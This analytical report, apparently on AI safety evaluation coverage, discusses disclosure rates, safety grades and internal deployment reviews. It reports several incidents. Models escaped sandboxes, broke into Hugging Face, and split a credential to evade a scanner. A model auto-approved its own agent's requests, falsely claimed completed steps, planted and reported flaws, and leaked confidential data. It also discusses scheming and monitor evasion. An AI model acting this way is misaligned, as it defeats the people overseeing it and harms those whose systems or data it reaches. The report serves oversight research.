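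The company would do better to compare each version with the last one it fully assessed. The same five-point criterion would then be met on February 10. Under their frameworks, Anthropic and OpenAI already make similar comparisons. Anthropic compares models with those whose risks it has publicly analysed, and OpenAI checks every six months for material changes since the last update. Both comparisons could detect gradual change, but only when someone makes them. If OpenAI had last reviewed such a model in January, the next scheduled review might not come until July. Neither framework sets a numerical threshold for a "significant" or "material" change.

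Comparing a system with the version originally assessed also gets harder when the system splits. Kwon and Casper note that one assessed system may lead to several variants, each adapted to a different purpose and changing separately. Each variant would need its own comparison with the original, and somebody would have to track them all.

### The case for developer discretion

There are good reasons not to require a full evaluation after every change. Suppose a full set of tests takes ten days and a model changes daily. Ten evaluations would then be running at once, and each would finish days after the company had replaced the version being tested. Most of the effort would go on changes that don't affect safety, such as a corrected date in a system prompt, and experts would have less time for models that might be dangerous.

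OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes the related point that developers can now improve models with less additional training than before, so they release them more often. OpenAI therefore uses tests that it can repeat with little effort for each release, and periodically checks them against deeper studies. According to the Frontier Governance Framework, a low score on these tests can help rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. The tests can therefore serve as a filter, with slower work by experts reserved for models that they don't clear.

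Discretion also avoids some of the drawbacks of fixed rules. Kwon and Casper consider a mechanical trigger, such as requiring an assessment once an internal model has used a certain amount of computing power. Developers would find this hard to manipulate, but it might not track risk well. It could catch a harmless model that summarises every meeting in the company and miss a dangerous one that runs for an hour a week. They also consider triggers based on what a model does, such as work that the company depends on or access to sensitive systems. These would track risk more closely, but regulators would have to rely on the developer's word about whether a model met them. Kwon and Casper also accept that badly drawn rules could burden legitimate research.

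Developers who have discretion can misjudge their own models. According to Constantin, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing, and OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then made the monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on all models at least as capable as Sol, even though it adds about 20% to the computing cost. Evaluation triggers that depend on a developer's estimate of a model's ability are vulnerable to the same mistake, because a developer whose estimate is too low skips the test that might have corrected it.

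A test run on time can still miss the problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had missed and that it discovered only during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned. A sensible rule would therefore also require evaluation when a model behaves surprisingly in use, even if the model hasn't changed.

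In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties, rather than developers themselves, to decide which developers must provide risk analyses and whether those analyses are good enough. It adds that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so developers wouldn't have to write a new one for every release.

Cost is a strong argument against fully evaluating every change, but a much weaker one against cheap, regular tests that compare a model with the last fully assessed version. In the February example, the company could have run the 200 hacking tasks once a week. Allowing for some random variation, the score would have risen about 3.5 points by February 7 and 7 points by February 14, so the company would probably have noticed the change by the middle of the month. This would have taken two short tests and then one full evaluation.

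## How many public releases come with safety results

Laws and safety frameworks mostly leave developers to decide when a model needs a new evaluation. One way to see what they do in practice is to check each public model release for published safety results. The share with results is a disclosure rate, which is a minimum for the share of releases that were evaluated.

*Beijing will not pace the frontier*, published in October 2026 by SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm in California, counts how many public releases from China's leading developers come with safety results. The evidence for American developers is more piecemeal and consists of system cards, reviews of documentation and expert grades.

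### A count of 857 Chinese releases

SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The companies were Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai.

| Safety information that SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A published result for that release | 31 | 3.6% |
| A claim without figures | 10 | 1.2% |
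| A mention in the press only | 3 | 0.4% |
| Nothing | 813 | 94.9% |

According to *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the count, SemiAnalysis accepted only specific published results tied to a particular version of a model. The results could concern harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A single table of refusal rates therefore counts, but an assurance that a model underwent rigorous testing doesn't. Many privacy and refusal tests have little to do with serious harm, so a count limited to evaluations of serious harm would probably be below 31.

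Only nine releases (1.1%) had a result by launch day. Another 16 got one later, after a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. Antipov doesn't account for the other six of the 31. The longest delays make a result much less useful. Anthropic took about five months to get from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, and at that pace a developer would have replaced its model long before a result appeared on day 349.

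The nine documents published by launch were often narrow. Four described the model's behavioural safety, and only three included tests of its abilities in hacking or biology. For readers mainly worried about catastrophic misuse, the relevant share is therefore 3/857, or 0.35%, about a tenth of the headline figure.

According to Antipov, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of such abilities. Z.ai released the model in stages. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) ranked the staged release and Z.ai's large investment in interpretability (the study of how models work internally) among the most significant safety moves by any Chinese developer so far.

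Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were about twice as likely as the average release to come with published safety results (7% against 3.6%). Antipov calls them the most noticeable gap because 93% had no published results, but the same was true of 96.4% of all releases (826 of 857). This is some evidence that companies publish results for their more capable models more often, though still rarely.

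Chinese regulation does little to raise these numbers. In September 2026 a national standards committee, TC260, published a new version of its AI safety framework, which mentions models that deceive their evaluators or escape from a closed test environment. But as Antipov points out, the framework sets no mandatory thresholds for the most powerful models, and developers are not required to test them for dangerous capabilities.

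### What the 3.6% can and can't show

SemiAnalysis found results for 31 of 857 releases, and its count identifies none that a developer admits to not having tested. The formula for partial information therefore puts the share that went through some safety evaluation at some point between 3.6% (31/857) and 100%. For evaluations before launch, the range is 1.1% to 100%. The upper bound is still 100% because a company that published its results after launch may have finished its tests beforehand.

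The upper end is certainly too high if only demanding evaluations count. It may be closer to correct if basic ones count too, since Chinese rules require companies to file a safety assessment with the authorities before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. Outsiders cannot see most of these filings.

The 3.6% figure is much more reliable as a measure of disclosure alone. It could be too low if SemiAnalysis overlooked some documents, but even if it had missed as many as it found, the share would be only 62/857, or 7.2%.

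The choice of unit has a bigger effect. SemiAnalysis counted different sizes and snapshots of a model as separate releases, so a company that publishes eight sizes of one model, with test results only for the largest, adds eight to the denominator and one to the numerator. Suppose instead that the 857 releases are grouped into families of five on average, which makes about 171 families. If each of the 31 results belongs to a different family, 18% of families have at least one. If the results cluster as tightly as possible, they cover only seven families, or 4%. Whether other sizes should inherit a result depends on the test. A small model is unlikely to be better at designing a virus than a large one with the same training, but it might be easier to jailbreak.

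Most of the 857 releases were also never near the frontier. Some date from 2021, before ChatGPT, and many are small or specialised, so a low rate among them isn't alarming in itself. The overall rate also doesn't show how often frontier models had published results. If 100 of the releases were close to the frontier, anywhere from 0 to 31 of those could have had them. A breakdown by capability would be far more useful than the total for judging severe risks.

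SemiAnalysis used the count to argue that Chinese safety policy restrains services already in use more than the development of new frontier models. The figures are consistent with that argument, but they cover only Chinese companies, so they don't show how American companies would do under the same rule, which includes every small model and dated snapshot in the denominator.

### Tests that happened but are hard to match to a model

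Some Chinese models have gone through safety tests whose results are hard for outsiders to trace. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Chinese government, has run a series of these tests since April 2024, and companies sign up to take part. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, describes some of the results and notes that CAICT has anonymised most of them.

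In July 2025, CAICT published assessments of 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model as controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Eleven of the 15 were therefore rated medium or high risk, but a reader can't tell from these totals alone which Alibaba models did well.

Another CAICT finding does not name the company. When testers tried to lure a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 into misbehaving, its rate of harmful output tripled. Under SemiAnalysis's rule, this worrying result could not count for any release, because nobody outside the test can tell which model it came from.

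Adding CAICT's tests to the SemiAnalysis count would raise the minimum only a little. All three companies are among the nine that SemiAnalysis covered. If all 15 models are among the 857 releases and none is among the 31 with published results, at least 46 releases (5.4%) went through some test. CAICT assessed models that write code, so its tests wouldn't count towards coverage by, say, a biology evaluation.

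Even published results are easy to overlook. Ding, who follows Chinese AI policy closely, concluded that the scope of CAICT's testing was shrinking, but later acknowledged having missed the coding assessments. In any large count, some releases marked "none found" may likewise have published results that the researchers missed.

### Flagship releases by American developers

The largest American developers normally publish a system card for a flagship model. The table lists several prominent 2026 releases from the two companies whose cards are discussed above.

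| Release | Date | Published safety results |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June | Alignment assessment of Mythos, with a similar level inferred for Fable |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 2026 | One system card for both |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | System card |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | September | Appendix to Astra's card, added September 22 |
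| OpenAI's dots | September 29 | Appendix to Astra's card |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November | System card |

The rows don't support a percentage because they leave out other models that both companies released during the year and don't cover Google, Meta or xAI. Every row would count as a simple "yes" for having published results, even though Fable 5 and Luna each didn't undergo tests that a related model did.

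Exceptions to the normal practice go back at least to 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March as an "experimental" model and published its safety results only weeks later, when many people were already using it. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Both companies treated a model that outsiders could use as not needing a system card at launch. If a developer can exclude a model from the count by calling it experimental or not quite frontier, the developer's disclosure rate can stay at 100% regardless of how little it publishes.

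By the end of 2025, all five companies had published documents with at least some safety content for their flagships. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared these documents and found large differences in emphasis. OpenAI's document for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations, including biology tests, hacking tests and attacks by several outside organisations. Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 had the most detail about the model as a working system, including studies of how it behaves as an agent and whether it exploits flaws in its training rewards. Google's for Gemini 3 combined safety evaluations with sections on training data and architecture. xAI's for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals, resistance to attacks and the risks of dual-use abilities (those with both helpful and harmful uses). Meta's for Llama 4 covered critical risks but also gave considerable space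 to the model's environmental footprint and to fine-tuning.

### What a model card usually contains

Mamirov and colleagues also looked beyond frontier models, at 100 model cards from Hugging Face. They checked whether each card covered 11 common topics in detail, only mentioned them, or left them out. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, performance metrics and computing requirements. About 65% had something on safety evaluation, and around 60% on bias and fairness, though many of these passages were superficial.

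That 65% and SemiAnalysis's 3.6% measure different things. A card counted as mentioning safety if it had even a vague sentence on the topic, while SemiAnalysis required an actual result for a specific version. Mamirov and colleagues also started with models that had a card, whereas SemiAnalysis started with releases, including any that came with almost no documentation. Even for cards on the site, 65% is approximate, since a random sample of 100 has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

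The researchers then built an automated system to score the public documentation of 50 models, including closed ones. For each topic, the system searches the web and passes what it finds to three language models, which each rate the material as detailed, superficial or absent. The majority rating becomes the score. This cost less than $3 in total. At that price, the system could track hundreds of releases as they come out, but it can't distinguish a report that its search missed from one that doesn't exist.

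The system awards up to 100 points. Safety evaluation, which covers topics such as jailbreaks, deception and made-up answers, accounts for 25, and a section on critical risks accounts for 20. That section includes five points for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and five for hacking. A developer could therefore publish nothing about either and still score 90. Describing the model's architecture earns four points, as many as describing tests for deception.

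Documentation of deception tests was also the biggest gap. Across the 50 models, developers lost 148 of a possible 200 points (four per model), or 74%, for missing or thin information on this topic. They lost 62% of the points for documentation on made-up answers and 58% for documentation on child safety. Public documentation of alignment evaluations is therefore sparse even among models that have plenty of it on other subjects.

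xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80% overall, while most providers scored below 60%. A high score means the documentation covers many topics in some detail, but the tests may still have been too easy, or the developer may not have acted on the results.

### Grades for flagship testing

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) examined the quality of testing more closely. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and seven outside experts graded that evidence from A+ to F.

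The index has 37 indicators in six areas. The most relevant area, Risk Assessment, covers tests that companies have run on their current flagship models, not promises about future ones. Its indicators are dangerous capability evaluations, how hard testers tried to bring out a model's full abilities, trials that measure how much the model helps people with dangerous tasks, independent review of the results, outside testing before release, and rewards for reporting flaws.

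| Company | Risk Assessment | Overall grade | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| xAI | D- | F | No |
| Z.ai | F | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

OpenAI scored slightly higher than the other two companies, with a C+, thanks to a broader set of evaluations and more varied outside testing. xAI was one of the top scorers for documentation in Mamirov and colleagues' review, yet the index reports "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations, with no data on whether its models can do AI research. The index also found no procedure at xAI linking a worrying result to a decision about release. The half-year between the two assessments could explain part of the contrast, but a points system for documentation would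 miss most of these problems whenever it was applied.

The grades partly reflect how much the companies reveal. The four companies that didn't answer the survey all got a D- or worse for Risk Assessment, and the panel had only public material to judge them on. Not answering doesn't explain every low grade, since Z.ai answered and still got an F. Z.ai's grade predates the staged release of GLM-5.3 in August.

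Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. The panel's standards may therefore be stricter than other experts'. This matters more for whether the leading companies deserve a C+ or a B than for the gap between them and the lowest-graded companies. Readers can't check how much individual members influenced the outcome, because each chose their own weights and the institute keeps their grades confidential.

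The index's grades help distinguish companies that have the same disclosure rate but may have done safety work of very different quality. They cover only flagship models and don't measure the fraction of releases that come with safety results.

### Tests by outsiders after release

Outside groups later test some of the models that developers release without safety results. The US government, for example, evaluated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after its release. According to ChinAI, a group at Peking University found that a short prompt about the distance between two paths in a tree could send DeepSeek's R1 into a chain of reasoning that it could not stop. CAICT and the Chinese company Ant Group jointly tested the full-size R1 and found sensitive content in 6% of its reasoning processes.

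Tests like these usually cover the product that people can use, an advantage over a developer's test of an earlier checkpoint. But an outsider testing a closed model normally faces all of its safeguards, and so can't easily tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or refuses to show it. Developers avoid this problem by testing helpful-only versions, which they rarely share.

Outside evaluators also have more freedom to publish once a model is on the market. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes several arrangements they have with companies. Under one, evaluators may publish after release without the company's approval if they tested the deployed model independently. Under another, a nondisclosure agreement covers the period before release, so the company reviews the report and may redact parts of it. METR published a full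 report on those terms. In other cases, the company writes its own summary or, as at OpenAI, has the final say over which excerpts go into the system card.

Before a model is released, evaluators' findings can still change the product or delay the launch, but the company has more control over what the public learns. Evaluators can speak more freely after release, when it is too late to affect the launch.

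A government can also intervene after a release, whether or not it publishes a test. The AI Safety Index reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 suspended within days of its public release in June, under an export-control directive that cited national security.

Outside safety tests can finish before a model's public launch but after the company has deployed it widely among its own staff, as happened in one case the institute recorded in 2025. The 2026 index recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after".

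## Models used inside the company before release

Employees of a frontier developer normally use a new model before anyone outside the company does. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that this period usually lasts weeks or months. A safety evaluation that ends just before the public launch can protect customers, but it comes too late to affect employees' earlier use of the model.

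Employees can also use a model in a riskier configuration than customers do. A customer might paste an invoice into a chat window for a summary, while an engineer at the developer may let the same weights edit the company's source code, read its internal messages and start jobs on its computers. Research runs can also be far larger than anything a customer would run. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI combined 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

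Some of the usual safeguards may be missing too. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who told reporters that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Chan did not cite a specific case, but OpenAI has acknowledged that it deliberately left safeguards off in the test during which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic has acknowledged that its models were running without the public versions' monitoring and classifiers when they hacked three companies. These incidents all happened during testing, so they don't show how often employees use models without safeguards in their everyday work.

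### The case for testing before staff use

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that AI developers modeled their testing on the wrong industries. Companies crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before sale because those products mainly endanger the people who buy them, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public even if it is never sold.

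METR describes several ways a model could cause harm before release. Someone could steal its weights. Employees could misuse it for ideological reasons or personal gain. The model could also pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to computers outside the company. METR concludes that developers should, at a minimum, test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

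An earlier test helps less with theft than with the other dangers. If it reveals a dangerous ability, the company can stop its staff from using the model, but someone can still steal the weights. METR therefore also wants developers to forecast what a model will be able to do before they train it, and to have adequate security ready. METR still considers testing before public release necessary, but not sufficient.

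Three months later, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) made a related argument in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, written for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They point out that a company has strong reasons to use its best model for its own AI research, where skilled people are scarce, and may prefer not to sell that model to competitors. Some models might therefore never leave the company, so they would never undergo a test scheduled for public release.

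The paper concentrates on two dangers. One is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. If a company unknowingly has a scheming model write the training code for the model's successor and review the successor's safety tests, the scheming model could influence both the successor and the evidence about whether it is safe. The other danger is that a few people gain great power from an internal model without the public or the government noticing.

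Stix and colleagues recommend evaluations for scheming before internal use, rules on which employees get access, and a dedicated team and board to supervise. They also propose a system card for internal deployment, which the company would share with selected staff and government agencies. Other industries offer precedents for this, and rules on dangerous pathogens, for instance, restrict who may handle them inside a laboratory, whether or not anyone plans to sell a product.

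The paper acknowledged that there was then no public evidence on whether companies used internal models with minimal scrutiny or with a lot of it. Its argument rested on incentives and on what future models might do. The events of 2026 provide better evidence, though some of it supports the opposing view.

### The case for learning from staff use

A company has much more control over its employees' use of a model than over its customers'. It knows who the employees are, can start with a small group, can record everything the model does, and can withdraw access without breaking anyone's contract. OpenAI argued in July 2026 that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so testing must be combined with limited, monitored use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) lists monitoring internal use as one of the company's ways of measuring alignment, along with conventional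 tests.

This argument is worth taking seriously because misbehaviour can be rare. If a model misbehaves in one of every 10,000 outputs, testers need about 30,000 outputs (roughly three divided by the rate) to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the rate is one in 500,000, they need about 1.5 million. Thousands of employees can produce that many in ordinary work, and they will put the model in situations that testers didn't think of.

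But monitoring internal use addresses only some of the dangers METR describes. It may deter employees from misusing the model, unless they can switch off the monitoring. It does not stop outsiders from stealing the weights. And if the model itself misbehaves, the company gets evidence only after the incident has begun.

The amount of harm depends on how fast someone can intervene. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI has since built a control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A similar delay could do more harm if employees had connected the model to the company's code.

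Testing a model before staff use it has its own risks. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation of hacking ability, so an earlier evaluation would have needed the same strong isolation. A company can also combine the two approaches by testing a model, giving it to a few people, and widening access as evidence comes in. The approaches differ mainly in how much testing should come first.

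### Six weeks with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5.1, on April 7, 2026. The model was so good at hacking that the company offered it only to selected partners, for defensive work. Employees had been using an early version since February 24, six weeks earlier.

Anthropic had let employees use earlier models as soon as it judged a checkpoint ready, based on evaluations during training. Mythos Preview looked so capable in training that the company, for the first time, added a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use.

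During those 24 hours, only a small testing group could use the model, and Anthropic kept it out of internal tools that let a model act on its own, such as its coding agent. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel:

- An automated audit looked for bad behaviour, including in a variant where researchers suppressed the model's awareness that it was being tested.
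- The team replayed a week of real coding requests from employees and watched how the model handled them.
- Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

The model refused to help with the thefts, and the team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. But the team also found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not. Research leaders reviewed the team's recommendation and allowed the wider use.

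The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which Anthropic discovered only by monitoring staff use. The company gives several reasons: the worst behaviour was rare, the automated auditor struggled to imitate very long sessions convincingly, a small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of real work, and a one-day deadline drew attention to the most blatant failures. The review was weakest on long, independent tasks, yet the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that staff often gave this model more access than earlier ones and checked on it less often.

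Monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of outputs. In one case, an earlier version of the model started a helper agent and wrote a script that automatically pressed the key to approve the helper's requests. Clear dishonesty appeared in less than 0.0002% of outputs. When asked to find flaws in software, earlier versions occasionally planted a flaw and reported it as a discovery, though only in an isolated test environment.

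In another group of cases, also less than 0.0002% of outputs, the model put confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open. The pages were meant for employees, and Anthropic saw no malicious intent. The company then added safeguards. At these rates, a one-day review would have needed a very large number of outputs to find the problem reliably. Anthropic found it through real use, after confidential information had already left the company's systems.

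These rates also depend on how much the monitoring can detect. Anthropic (2026) corrected its separate risk update for the model three days after publication to clarify that it had tested only one key component of the monitoring system against attack. The true rates may therefore be higher.

Employees mostly encountered worse behaviour than the outside partners did. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, while Anthropic describes the final version as greatly improved. The version staff received on February 24 had gone through the 24-hour review but not the full set of evaluations reported in April, which mainly covered the final version. The review covers later internal versions only to the extent that its findings carry over to them.

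### OpenAI pauses a long-running model

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods. On July 20, it disclosed that limited internal use of the model had revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed.

One of these involved a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told its model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which asked entrants to post on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment it ran in, and then posted the entry. Earlier models had given up when they met the same barrier. OpenAI quickly closed the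 entry, but several other participants had already copied the method.

In another case, the model tried to get other entrants' private solutions from the system that graded a problem. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it recognised a login credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never read the whole credential. OpenAI's controls checked one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable on its own.

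OpenAI paused staff access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it, and gave users a clearer view of what the model had done. The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model logged into an employee's other computers and tried to log into colleagues' computers, without a good reason.

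OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This is encouraging, but a replay of known failures mostly shows that the safeguards work against those failures, and is weaker evidence that they would work against new ones.

Mowshowitz, on the blog thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and reporting the failures so openly, but argued that the underlying problem remained because the model was still inclined to break out of its restrictions to finish a task, and models will get better at evading monitors as they improve. OpenAI also reports that training against the new tests led to safer behaviour in use, but its most detailed results concern catching bad actions rather than how often the model attempts them.

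Neither company's first round of tests was enough. This supports OpenAI's argument for gradual deployment more than it supports skipping tests beforehand. Both companies responded by planning or building better tests, and Anthropic says it will repeat its review for future models despite what the first one missed.

### Reviews at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI described a more formal arrangement in *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18, 2026. A model now needs one safety review to move from research to staff use and another to move from staff use to release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. The table follows the account in 日本時事新聞.

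| Stage | Where the model works | Tests before the stage | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers without internet access | None listed | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Outside isolation, with access to the internet, Slack, source code and company infrastructure | Alignment and monitorability | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Products for people and organisations outside the company | More alignment and safety evaluations, plus outside tests for the most capable models | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of suspicious users |

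Monitorability is how easily a monitor can tell that a model is misbehaving. For instance, a model that writes down its plan to cheat while reasoning is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. Before staff use a new model, OpenAI also replays records of employees' coding sessions to see how the model tends to behave. It installs the same classifiers against hacking and biological weapons that it uses in its public products. By default, employees who use its coding agent must turn on an automatic check that returns risky actions to them for review.

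These rules meet much of what Stix and colleagues asked for, since they require tests of a model's behaviour before employees use it widely. METR also asked for dangerous capability evaluations by that point. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for such evaluations during development, but the tests listed for moving a model to staff use concern alignment and monitorability. OpenAI carries out the reviews itself. Its Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

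Anthropic's nearest equivalent to OpenAI's rule is the 24-hour review. OpenAI's rule covers the whole path from research to release, while Anthropic described its review of Mythos Preview as a coarse check for the most acute dangers. But Anthropic has published much more about the results of applying its review to a particular model, including what the review missed, so outsiders can more easily judge how much protection it gave.

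The evidence about Google is weaker because it doesn't describe an actual review. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with extending its safety framework to internal deployment, and the company told the institute that it had fully implemented version 3.1 of the framework. But a framework can cover internal use without requiring a test before that use begins. The institute also found it unclear which body inside the company could halt a deployment independently of senior executives.

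### What companies say about their own practice

The Future of Life Institute has surveyed companies for its AI Safety Index. Only three of them responded for the July 2025 edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Five took part in the December 2, 2025 edition (Cumming, 2025, *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*), and five in the July 2026 edition.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
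|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| Z.ai | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| xAI | Answered | Answered | Did not answer |
| Anthropic | Did not answer | Answered | Answered |
| Google DeepMind | Did not answer | Answered | Answered |
| Meta | Did not answer | Did not answer | Answered |
| DeepSeek | Did not answer | Did not answer | Did not answer |

The two later surveys asked companies whether outside evaluators had finished their tests before "broad" internal deployment, meaning that many teams had the model for normal use. OpenAI answered "after" both times. In the December survey from the Future of Life Institute, one other company answered "before". Another said that the only categories in which all outside tests had finished before broad deployment were scheming, hacking and situational awareness (whether a model recognises its own circumstances). In the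 July 2026 survey, at least one company answered "before".

The question covers only outside evaluators, so an answer of "after" doesn't mean OpenAI's employees used an untested model. The answers predate the reviews OpenAI introduced later in 2026, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3. But those reviews may not change OpenAI's answer, since the company still lists outside tests as a step before release, not before staff use.

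Companies differed even more in what they required for internal deployment. In December, one reported no formal risk management requirements, while another required the same effort as for external deployment. OpenAI cited its rule that models at the Critical level need extra safeguards during development. It said it had no such models and expected to update its framework before it had one. But the existing version was still in force when OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra had reached that level.

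OpenAI was more cautious in the summer survey, telling the Future of Life Institute that internal deployment becomes a concern in itself once a model reaches the High level in hacking. Such a model might succeed in sabotaging research or copying itself elsewhere if it were also inclined to try and could work independently for long periods. OpenAI said a powerful reasoning model reviewed the sessions of its standard internal coding agents, including their private reasoning. Another company reported formal requirements for internal deployment that were less strict than those for external deployment.

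These answers are useful because companies rarely publish such details elsewhere. But they are self-reported, and a multiple-choice answer doesn't show which tests a company ran or on which model version. Each answer also covers either a company's general policy for frontier models or a single release, so nobody can use the answers to count how many internal models were tested.

### What outsiders cannot count

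Outsiders don't know how many internal models a developer has, how long employees use each one, or how many it never releases. The laws that require companies to assess or report risks from internal use don't make a full list of these models public.

The internal models that outsiders know about became public for unusual reasons. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to partners, and OpenAI's long-running model solved a famous problem. According to 日本時事新聞, the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in was a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI had no plans to release. If it had stayed inside its test environment, the public might never have heard of it. A model that spent six months fixing bugs without incident would leave no public trace, so the known cases can't show how often internal models cause trouble.

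Even for known models, the length of internal use is often unclear. The start date Anthropic gave for Mythos Preview was 42 days before the model's announcement. OpenAI announced its long-running model's mathematical result about two months before the July report. It did not say when employees began using the model or how long the pause lasted, so the number of days in service is unknown.

The coverage fraction is especially hard to estimate for unreleased models because outsiders don't know how many a developer has. If a developer is known to have reviewed three internal models before staff use, those could be all of its internal models or a tenth of them.

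A developer could resolve much of this without revealing what its models can do. It could publish how many models it uses internally and, for each one, when staff first had access, when it was first reviewed, and whether it was later released or retired. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest that reports on internal risk can generally focus on the most capable or riskiest model. That is a sensible use of experts' time, but a coverage figure must also include the models that nobody considered risky enough to report. Embedded assessors, outside evaluators with employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, could check that the list is complete.

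## Training checkpoints and the version that ships

Developers save many checkpoints while training a model and release only one or a few. The checkpoint that testers evaluated may differ from the one that ships, in which case the published results describe a slightly different model. A developer may also run a checkpoint during training before anyone has evaluated it.

### Which version the tests used

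In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the published testing of eight companies' flagship models. It recorded that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had run their final rounds of safety evaluations on the released versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4. This was an improvement for OpenAI, which had tested a near-final version of o1. The institute's entries for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 include no such statement, so it is unclear whether the tested and released versions matched.

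A matching version means little without tests. The institute also recorded a match for Z.ai's GLM-4.6, but found no mention of tests for that model in biology and chemistry, hacking, automated AI research or scheming. The statements about matching versions appear only in the comparison's biology and chemistry section, so they may not apply to other tests. They also refer to "final rounds", so earlier rounds may have used other checkpoints.

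Anthropic's 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more specific. Anthropic used the final version by default and also identified in each section which of the two configurations it tested. It used Mythos to measure the model's underlying abilities and Fable to measure what ordinary customers encounter. Anthropic probably kept this policy for version 5.2, since Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences between the introduction to the 5.2 card and those of earlier cards.

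| Release | Version tested | Exceptions and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 (2025) | Released version in the final rounds | Earlier rounds may have used other versions |
| GLM-4.6 (2025) | Released version in the final rounds | No mention of tests in the four areas |
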